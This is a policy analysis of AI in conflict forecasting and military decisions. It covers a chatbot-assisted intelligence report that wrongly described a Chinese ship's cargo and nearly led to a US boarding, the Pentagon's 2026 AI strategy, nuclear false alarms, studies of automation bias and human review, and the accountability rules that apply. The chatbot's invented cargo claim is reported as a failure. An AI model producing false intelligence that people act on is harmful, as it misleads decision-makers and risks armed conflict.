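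Commanders treated the intelligence as accurate. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's text, cites four sources who described subsequent plans to intercept a ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air.

Officials examined a report on a Chinese ship's cargo more closely only just before the U.S. military was due to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They found that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had got the cargo wrong. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

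The check came at almost the last moment when commanders could still recall the aircraft and stand down the boarding party. They could not have reversed a boarding once armed Americans were on a Chinese ship. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis.

Many news outlets carried the story, but their accounts come from CNN's, so their agreement is not extra confirmation.

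#### What nobody has disclosed

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN did not say where the ship was heading. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is also unknown which checks the report passed before it circulated and whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

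The most important missing detail is why officials rechecked the intelligence. If a rule requires staff to verify it before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky and might not catch the next false report.

Which chatbot the analyst used also matters. If the analyst typed secret material into a public chatbot, it left the government's networks, which would be a serious breach in itself. If the chatbot was an internal tool with access to secret databases, somebody in government had presumably approved the connection. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers staff commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the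 Defense Department.

#### How the handoffs hid the error

A chatbot's conclusions can be harder to check when it combines open and secret sources. In a hypothetical example, a public trade register lists a shipment of industrial pumps, and an intercepted message describes the delivery as urgent. Neither source mentions nuclear weapons. A chatbot could combine them into the claim that the pumps are for a nuclear programme. Readers would not know that the nuclear link was a guess, and most could not look up the intercept.

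Formatting the report then removed the last visible sign of where the claim came from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard format as one that military decision-makers are used to trusting. That trust makes sense when an analyst has weighed the sources before writing, but software can reproduce the format without anyone having weighed them.

The short standard brief that Sweijs and Teer recommend makes any warning more persuasive, including a bad one. If an official copies "30% risk" from a conflict forecast into a brief without naming the event, the period or the model, the reader lacks the information needed to question it.

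A simple remedy would be a required field in every report that lists which statements software produced and the documents each one is based on. An officer planning the boarding could then have asked to see the manifest. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that its agencies use different tools under different rules. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

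Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship report, the strike on the school in Minab, and whether there have been other serious undisclosed failures. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, names Special Operations Command Pacific as the distributor of the false report. CNN's account identifies that command only as the source of the information about the manifest. An investigation could establish whether one command made both the original report and the false one.

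### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

A few months before the false report, the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt AI faster. The memorandum, dated 9 January 2026, sets out seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026).

Agent Network is the project that most directly links intelligence to action. It is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The memo does not specify which of these steps an agent may take without human approval. "Decision support" suggests that people would still decide, but "execution" could mean anything from drafting an order to carrying it out.

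Another project, Open Arsenal, promises to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". This refers to using technical intelligence to develop new military capabilities, not to launching strikes sooner after a warning. For example, engineers might use information about an enemy drone's radio link to build a jammer.

Project Grant may be closer to conflict warning. It aims to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean repositioning forces in response to forecasts of what an opponent will do, but the memo gives no further explanation.

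#### Access to data and pressure for speed

The strategy would make it much easier to connect military databases. The department's chief AI office can order the release of any departmental data to people with security clearance and a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines. An office that refuses must justify the refusal within seven days. Similar rules are to apply to intelligence data. The rule could help close gaps like the one that kept an analyst's remark about the Minab school out of the targeting database. It also means that anyone who wants to keep a source's information separate must justify doing so.

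Speed is the memo's main theme. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in law. The department also wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test how a model handles material such as cargo manifests.

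The memo requires officials to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how often staff use it and how it affects missions. It does not require them to count false reports or operations halted because of them. The late check that stopped the boarding would appear only as a delay in the memo's speed measures.

Speed is a reasonable goal because a warning that arrives after an attack is useless. Faster analysis could also leave commanders more time to check the evidence, if they use the time saved that way. Ynet reports that several veteran intelligence officials instead see AI increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly.

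The memo does not require human approval before the use of force, though other documents may. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the memo refers to classified annexes that could contain further limits. But the memo also orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, without naming the rules this would change.

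It is unclear which chatbot the analyst used, so the false ship report can't be blamed on the strategy. But the memo sets out a plan to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification, which means more people could make a similar mistake. Within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar.

### Missile warning and the 1983 false alarm

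Missile warning is the extreme case of a machine alert that could lead to force, because there is so little time to check the alert and a mistake could be catastrophic. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Detecting the launch and passing on the warning take up part of that time, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles that cannot be recalled.

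Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. The duty officer at the warning centre, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. A real American first strike would probably have used hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not detected any missiles either, although this was weak evidence at first because radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert.

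The rule for indicators shows why the small number of missiles mattered. Suppose that before considering the number, Petrov thought a real attack and a malfunction were equally likely. If only 1% of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but 50% of malfunctions would show so few, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The chance of a real attack then falls from 50% to about 2%. The satellite system could report launches, but a person who understood nuclear strategy had to recognize that such a small attack made no sense.

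Petrov's reasoning would have been dangerous in November 1979, when training data got into the live computer system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The large number of missiles would have made the alarm look more real. Officers identified the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, which had detected nothing.

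Petrov's part in preventing a nuclear war is hard to measure. He could pass on a warning but had no authority to launch missiles, and Soviet leaders might have waited for confirmation from radar whatever he reported. Still, if he had reported that the attack was real, they would have received the warning when tensions were already high.

#### Detection today

Modern missile warning is partly automated. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and software compares the signal with those of known missiles and estimates where the missile will land. Ground radars then track the missile and provide a separate check, because a reflection that triggers a false infrared detection should not also appear on radar. Crews judge whether the warning is real and report to commanders, who would inform the political leadership.

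Much of this process is secret, including the exact signals that set off an alarm. There is good reason for this, since an opponent who knew the thresholds could try to avoid them or cause false alarms. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out how often the software is wrong, or how much the crew's judgement depends on what the software has already filtered out.

### Public commitments to human control

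Governments have made their clearest promises of human control about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the warning as well as the launch order. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its summary of their meeting.

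Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's term for AI.

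Bessent described the scope of the agreement in different ways. One description, "any military decisions", would include a decision to send a drone or raise an alert. But in the same interview, Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. These narrower versions would allow a machine to handle the smaller steps before a major operation. Bessent did not specify in any of these statements what a person has to do to count as "involved".

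The two governments' public accounts also differ. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's account describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and it does not mention military decisions. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details and that the White House did not answer a request for more information.

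Bessent gave this version of the agreement in a television interview, and none of these news accounts cites a written text. The leaders may have agreed only in conversation, or their officials may have written the agreement down. Without a public text, neither country could easily show that the other had broken the promise. The written commitment of 2024 was also non-binding, but its wording was clear.

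The talks may have produced a more practical result. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent had already met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related threats. If it covered military errors, this dialogue could help in a case like that of the Chinese ship. American officials could have asked about the cargo before sending a boarding party, although they might have been reluctant to reveal their suspicions or trust the answer.

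Even the broadest version of Bessent's statement would not have ruled out the boarding, because a person asked the chatbot about the manifest, a person sent out the report, and people planned the operation. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the US military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed them.

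## What human review adds and when it fails

Promises of human involvement, such as the one Bessent described, rarely specify which step a person controls. People make decisions at six or more points in producing and using a conflict forecast, and a person at one point may be unable to catch an error introduced at another.

| Point | What a person decides | Error the person could catch |
|---|---|---|
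| Choosing sources | Which outlets, accounts and datasets to use | A region that no source covers |
| Coding events | What happened, where, and how many died | An implausible death toll in one report |
| Picking the target | What the model forecasts, such as deaths or displacement | A measure that doesn't match the user's problem |
| Setting the threshold | Which scores count as alarms | A cutoff that misses too many conflicts |
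| Editing the output | Whether to change, annotate or withhold a forecast | A score that conflicts with recent news |
| Approving action | Whether to send money, diplomats or forces | A response that the evidence doesn't justify |

The people who choose the sources, target and threshold make those choices for hundreds of forecasts at once, so they do not examine any single warning. Coders examine individual reports but do not see the forecast. Only an editor or an approving official can stop a particular warning before anyone acts on it, and they often have just a number or a short brief to judge it by.

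A "human in the loop" can have very different roles. Sentry's observers in Syria only reported aircraft sightings, while the officials who rechecked the report about the Chinese ship were able to halt the boarding.

People also decide whether to use a forecasting system at all. Albrecht recommends that UN member states apply the precautionary principle to this decision, treating possible serious harm as a reason for caution even without proof, and develop a common procedure with researchers and peace operators. The American think tank Brookings (2020) expected military AI to increase the need for human judgement, because military problems are often ambiguous and reliable data is often scarce.

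Review improves a warning system only if the reviewer can tell good alarms from bad ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 country-months, the model raised about 58 alarms, of which 8 were right. A reviewer who rejects half of the false alarms and a tenth of the correct ones raises precision from 14% to about 23%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%. A reviewer who is equally sceptical of every alarm, and rejects half of the correct ones along with half of the false ones, leaves precision at 14% and cuts recall to 40%.

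### Too much trust and too little

Human review can fail when reviewers accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias) or reject it even when they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths in air defence, which is a different task from conflict warning. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also blames an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified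 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

#### Experiments on aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

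People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

The evidence for that curve is weaker than the sample size suggests. The curve is based on every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more bias. Few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Those who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with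 over 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the estimated probability of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues did not test this, and the comparison group had taken part three years earlier. The cadets are future officers, so their results may not apply to experienced analysts.

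Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested instead of still in training (8.5% against 4.6%). The "tested" advisers were no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, but Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A ministry's staff might respond the same way to a supplier's claim that its model has been extensively validated.

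In the study, algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed a correct first answer. Each cadet completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 cadet rounds would have included AI advice, which is close to the study's total of 516.

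#### Distrust after errors

Better evidence of aversion comes from experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites this work and notes that people generally tolerate human errors more readily than algorithmic ones.

Officials who use conflict forecasts have many chances to develop this distrust, because at a precision of 14% they see about six false alarms for every correct one, even if the model performs as well as anyone could expect. In peaceful countries, however, the same model is nearly always right when it raises no alarm. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate. An official could therefore become too sceptical of the model's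 alarms and too trusting of the model when it raises none. The West Point study could not test the second problem because its participants always received a recommendation before they could correct themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This is a reason to let officials adjust forecasts, but adjusting a forecast slightly may make officials more comfortable with it without making it more accurate.

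#### Senior officers

The most expert participants were senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who took part in a survey experiment in October 2023. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that they trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal and precise, when people kept some control over it, and when it was under international oversight. Such decisions are similar to those that follow a conflict warning, but the experiment measured the officers' trust in hypothetical systems, not their ability to spot a wrong answer. None of these studies tested diplomats or intelligence analysts reviewing a conflict forecast.

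### Forecasting together

The experiment closest to conflict forecasting ran from April to November 2019 and was funded by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Benjamin and colleagues report that 1,085 participants, who were paid online workers rather than experts, forecast 398 real events, including battle deaths, election results, disease outbreaks and oil prices.

The researchers randomly assigned 547 participants to see historical data alone, the data with a model's forecast, or the data with several models they could adjust. A separate team ran a comparison group of 538 people on another platform, without charts or machine forecasts.

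The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its standard form is

B = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the forecast probability of outcome k, and oₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A 20% forecast of a coup scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if there is no coup and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if there is one. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

The best joint method scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the best human-only method's 0.3398, though the standardised difference was small (d = 0.126). The joint method drew on more people, because it also used the human-only group's forecasts, and it had a better formula for pooling their answers. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these two advantages account for about 97% of the improvement. However, some of the people had seen model forecasts before giving their own, so the models may have contributed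 indirectly.

Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The researchers also let participants adjust the models, partly to reduce aversion to them, but participants rarely used the option and it did not help. Half an hour of training in probability and in when to trust a model had a larger effect on individual accuracy (d = 0.56).

Machine forecasts were most useful when there were too few human forecasters to cover the questions. In simulations that removed some of the human forecasts, adding machine forecasts protected accuracy. This could matter to a small team that has to cover every country each month.

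The models' worst forecasts came mainly from faulty data. For example, technical problems in the platform corrupted counts based on ACLED's events. Staff usually had to rebuild a series from its source by hand to find such a fault, so a reviewer who saw only the final probability would have had little chance of noticing it.

#### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

People and machines can also answer separately, so that neither influences the other. In the procedure that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose for yes-or-no questions, one person and a machine each give an answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. With independent errors, the chance of a correct result is

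A = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

where h is the chance that a person is right and m is the chance that the machine is right. The three terms cover the cases in which the person and machine are both right, only the first person is right and the second agrees, and only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time. The procedure also needs an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

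Berger and colleagues tested the idea on six existing datasets, two on geopolitical forecasting and the others on skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. In all six, it beat the human majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but did worse than the machine alone, partly because people and machines often made the same mistakes. The test recombined old answers, so it does not show how carefully people would work if they knew a machine would check them.

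In conflict warning, the procedure also fails when the first reviewer and the machine agree on a wrong answer, because nobody else looks at the case. This is more likely if they rely on the same data.

The machine's threshold also determines how much power the reviewers have. At a threshold of zero, the machine always raises an alarm, so a warning goes out unless both reviewers reject it. If the threshold is so high that the machine never raises an alarm, a warning goes out only if both reviewers support it. An official who did not know the threshold could not tell how likely one reviewer's rejection was to stop a warning.

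### Explanations and error detection

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's advice without helping them recognise when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions still improved overall, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

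Some participants could also see two separate AI assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, even though it was no more likely to be right. When they disagreed, people's decisions did not change. Judging car prices is very different from forecasting civil war, but an official might find agreement between a model based on news and one based on death counts just as convincing.

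Other experiments are less discouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies in which the effect of explanations depended on the task. People who saw explanations were the most likely to recover from the AI's errors in one task and the least likely in another, though the differences in the latter were not statistically significant. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites evidence that longer explanations increase people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cites work in which explanations helped by showing people where the model's reasoning differed from their own.

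Giving reviewers access to the underlying evidence looks more promising than explaining the system. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment where explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that get users to consider the evidence themselves from methods that explain the system. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues also favours independent checking. For a conflict forecast, that would mean linking to the event records and news reports behind a score, as EMBERS did, before adding a chart of the factors that drive the score.

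### What a reviewer needs

Lushenko quotes a demanding standard for supervising military AI, under which the operator has adequate information about the system and its context, has had training, and can intervene in time. For conflict warnings, the experiments and the failures in earlier cases suggest these conditions:

| Condition | Why it matters | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A rushed reviewer can do little more than accept or refuse | The time between receiving a warning and deciding |
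| Independent evidence | Evidence from the model's own sources repeats its errors | An estimate the reviewer wrote before seeing the score |
| Access to sources | A final score hides faults in the data | A log of which reports the reviewer opened |
| Authority to refuse | A reviewer without it can only watch | The written rule, and who can overrule a refusal |
| A record of refusals | Nobody can otherwise tell whether review helps | Each refusal, the reason and what happened next |

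Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. The people who reviewed the building in Minab apparently had enough time but did not have the analyst's remark.

The number of refusals is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves every forecast may be careless or may be seeing only good forecasts. An operator could test reviewers by planting errors, such as a death toll ten times too high, in some of the forecasts in a training copy of the system. If reviewers caught 6 of 20 planted errors, the operator could estimate that they catch about 30% of similar errors.

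The main difficulty in reviewing a monthly country forecast is the number of countries. At an hour each, 190 countries would take one analyst more than a working month. The analyst could instead make a quick estimate for every country before seeing the model's scores, then closely review the countries where the estimate and the score differ most, with a colleague to settle the hardest cases. Reviewing a random sample of the other countries would help catch errors that the analyst and the model share.

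Reviewers have no time to read reports during an urgent alert, so the operator has to prepare the review in advance. The reviewer needs a clear right to refuse and a second source that does not share the first one's faults, such as radar to check a satellite's missile warning. If neither is available, a response that commanders can undo, such as sending a drone, is safer than relying on the reviewer's instinct.

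### The case for less editing

Human editing does not always improve accuracy. The machine alone did best in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

A model applies the same rule every time, while two reviewers may treat the same score differently, and one reviewer may treat it differently from one day to the next. When the warning is a siren, even a good reviewer could delay it by the minutes people need to reach a shelter. Reviewers are also open to political pressure. A diplomat negotiating a trade deal may want a lower risk score for the other country, and a desk officer seeking a bigger budget may prefer a higher one.

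Even when no one edits the scores, officials can still exert political pressure by influencing the choice of target or threshold. This pressure may be harder to notice than a change to one country's score, though anyone who can inspect the published rules can challenge them.

An operator could allow editing but keep both versions of each forecast and score them later. Suppose a model gives ten countries a 20% risk of war, an editor lowers each to 10%, and two of them go to war. The edited forecasts get better (lower) scores in the eight peaceful countries, 0.02 against 0.08, but worse scores in the other two, 1.62 against 1.28. The average over all ten is 0.32 for the model and 0.34 for the editor, so the edits made the forecasts slightly worse overall despite improving eight of them. Over several years, the operator could use the same record to check whether the editor tended to lower the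 risk estimates for friendly governments.

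## Who answers for wrong, harmful or ignored warnings

An operator that keeps both the model's forecast and the editor's version can check which was more accurate. Finding out who should answer for a bad outcome takes more records, because many people handle a warning before anyone acts on it. The trainee who built risk maps of South Sudan for the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative notes that responsibility is often diffuse when a model misses a threat or raises a false alarm.

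### Four kinds of failure

A warning system can miss a conflict, raise a false alarm that leads to action, give a correct warning that nobody acts on, or do harm through the warning itself.

| Failure | Who might be answerable | Records an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflict | The data collector, the modeller, or an analyst who lowered the score | The input data as they stood, the archived forecast and any edits |
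| False alarm that led to action | The supplier, the analyst, or the official who acted | The warning as the official saw it, with its probability and sources |
| Correct warning without a response | An analyst who failed to pass it on, or the decision-maker | Who received the warning and when, what they decided and why |
| Harmful warning | The publisher, and anyone who used the warning to hurt people | The publisher's assessment of the risks, and evidence that the attackers used the forecast |

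A missed conflict does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because even unlikely conflicts sometimes happen. An investigator can fairly blame the modeller only after comparing many forecasts with what happened, or after finding a specific error in the data or code.

Gaps in the data are easier to trace. In February 2025 the International Organisation for Migration (IOM) began tracking displacement in 25 Somali districts. It cut this to 15 districts in July and later to five because it lacked funding, according to its *Somalia*. If thousands of people fled one of the other 20 districts and a model missed it, the donors would share responsibility with the modeller. An outsider could connect the missed displacement to the lack of funding because IOM published the cuts.

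Investigators should judge an official who acts on a false alarm by whether the evidence at the time justified the response. For the false report about the Chinese ship, they would need the finished report, the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, and any contract listing the checks the supplier had promised. They would also have to rule out that the response prevented a conflict, since a correct warning would then look like a false alarm.

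When a warning is ignored, an investigator first has to establish whether it reached anyone who could act. Commanders reportedly set aside alerts about outdated records before the Minab strike, which made that decision theirs. But a foreign minister can't answer for a forecast that never left an analyst's inbox. The Exchange reports Ambassador Ngoga's view that many African countries struggle to turn analysis into measures such as mediation. If no rule names the official who must respond to a warning, nobody has clearly failed when it goes unanswered.

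Harm from a warning is the hardest failure to prove. In United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a warning can shift resources, stigmatise nations or justify intervention, but he gives no examples. A real case would be hard to recognise because a government that arrests its opponents after a forecast might have planned to do so anyway. The government is responsible for the arrests, but the forecast's publisher shares some of the blame if it could have foreseen the danger and published without considering it. A careful publisher therefore has good reason to record its assessment of the danger before publishing.

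### What the rules cover

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and border control. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, does not include conflict forecasting. One of the nearest entries covers systems that assess the risk posed by a person entering the EU. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains that this entry does not cover systems that use aggregate data to anticipate migration flows, because their outputs do not concern identifiable people. By the same reasoning, the entry would not cover a forecast of deaths in a Sudanese district.

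A conflict forecast could still become part of a high-risk system. The Commission gives the example of a tool that calculates how often people on each travel route overstay their visas, combined with a simple rule that uses those rates to flag named travellers. The combination is high-risk, although neither part would be on its own. A border agency's system that flagged travellers because their home district had a high forecast risk of war would presumably be high-risk too.

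*Article 2* of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could therefore cover a model when an aid ministry uses it but not when a defence ministry does. A recital reproduced by DATUREX confirms that the Act does not cover a civilian system when it is used for military purposes. The exclusion probably covers the prediction hub in Munich. Whether it covers foreign ministries is less certain because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

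The Act also exempts most open-source systems and those that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. VIEWS might qualify as open-source. It seems less likely to qualify for the research exemption, because governments use its forecasts for planning.

Even for the listed high-risk uses, the new duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amendments that postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date. A civilian conflict forecast can therefore fall within the Act's general scope and still carry few duties.

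#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, has drawn up a convention that fits conflict forecasting better. The convention defines AI to include systems that generate predictions. It applies to public authorities, and to companies working for them, when their use of AI could interfere with human rights. Governments that join must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, and accountability for harm. As worded, the convention would cover a foreign ministry's forecast that could, for example, expose people to reprisals.

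But the convention excludes national defence altogether, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security exemption as a blanket one. A ministry that regards foreign wars as a threat to national security could probably use it to exempt an entire warning system.

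The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, none of them African states. Only the EU, which is not a member of the Council, had ratified.

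#### American national security rules

American policy changed on 5 June 2026, when the Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum known as NSM-25. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* says that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI and set out steps to protect rights. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House calls NSM-25 outdated and argues that it burdened AI adoption.

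The new memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It covers conflict forecasts that American intelligence analysts use, and perhaps those at the State Department, but not those that universities publish. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting the Constitution and the privacy of American citizens, which gives little protection to people in the country a forecast describes. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and some of its rules are to appear in a classified annex.

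For civilian agencies, the main test is whether an AI output is "high impact". The version that the Department of Homeland Security adopted in 2026 covers outputs that are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or safety. A forecast that released aid by itself might meet the test, but one that officials read alongside other briefings probably would not. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe every forecast as one input among several. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can also waive any requirement of its policy, including bans on particular uses.

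#### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is about weapons. The original 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. A conflict forecast doesn't select or engage targets, and neither did the chatbot behind the false ship report.

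This could change if the Pentagon broadened the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That might cover some tactical warning software, but probably not a monthly estimate of deaths.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether it did. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement over the use of force. Outsiders would find it hard to assess the effect of any change because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

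#### United Nations principles and resolutions

In 2022, the heads of UN agencies endorsed ten principles for using AI, including doing no harm, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The principles clearly apply to a civilian forecast by UNDP or IOM. But they are internal policy, and UN bodies generally have immunity from national courts, so a Somali family harmed because of a forecast would depend mainly on the agency's own complaints procedure.

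The UN General Assembly has passed separate resolutions on civilian and military AI. One from March 2024 promotes safe and trustworthy AI and expressly covers only non-military systems, which would include most conflict forecasts. Another, from December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and would be relevant if an army used a forecast to position its forces. Neither resolution is binding or sets specific rules for forecasting.

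Ordinary freedom-of-information law, which produced the slides on Germany's PREVIEW, may currently be more useful to an outsider than any of these AI rules.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can protect people as well as officials, and the strongest argument for it is that most alarms are false. In the example of 1,000 country-months, the model raised about 58 alarms, 50 of them for countries where no conflict was coming. If governments responded to one in ten published alarms by arresting their opponents, about five of the six crackdowns would happen in those countries. A crackdown could also start the violence the model wrongly predicted.

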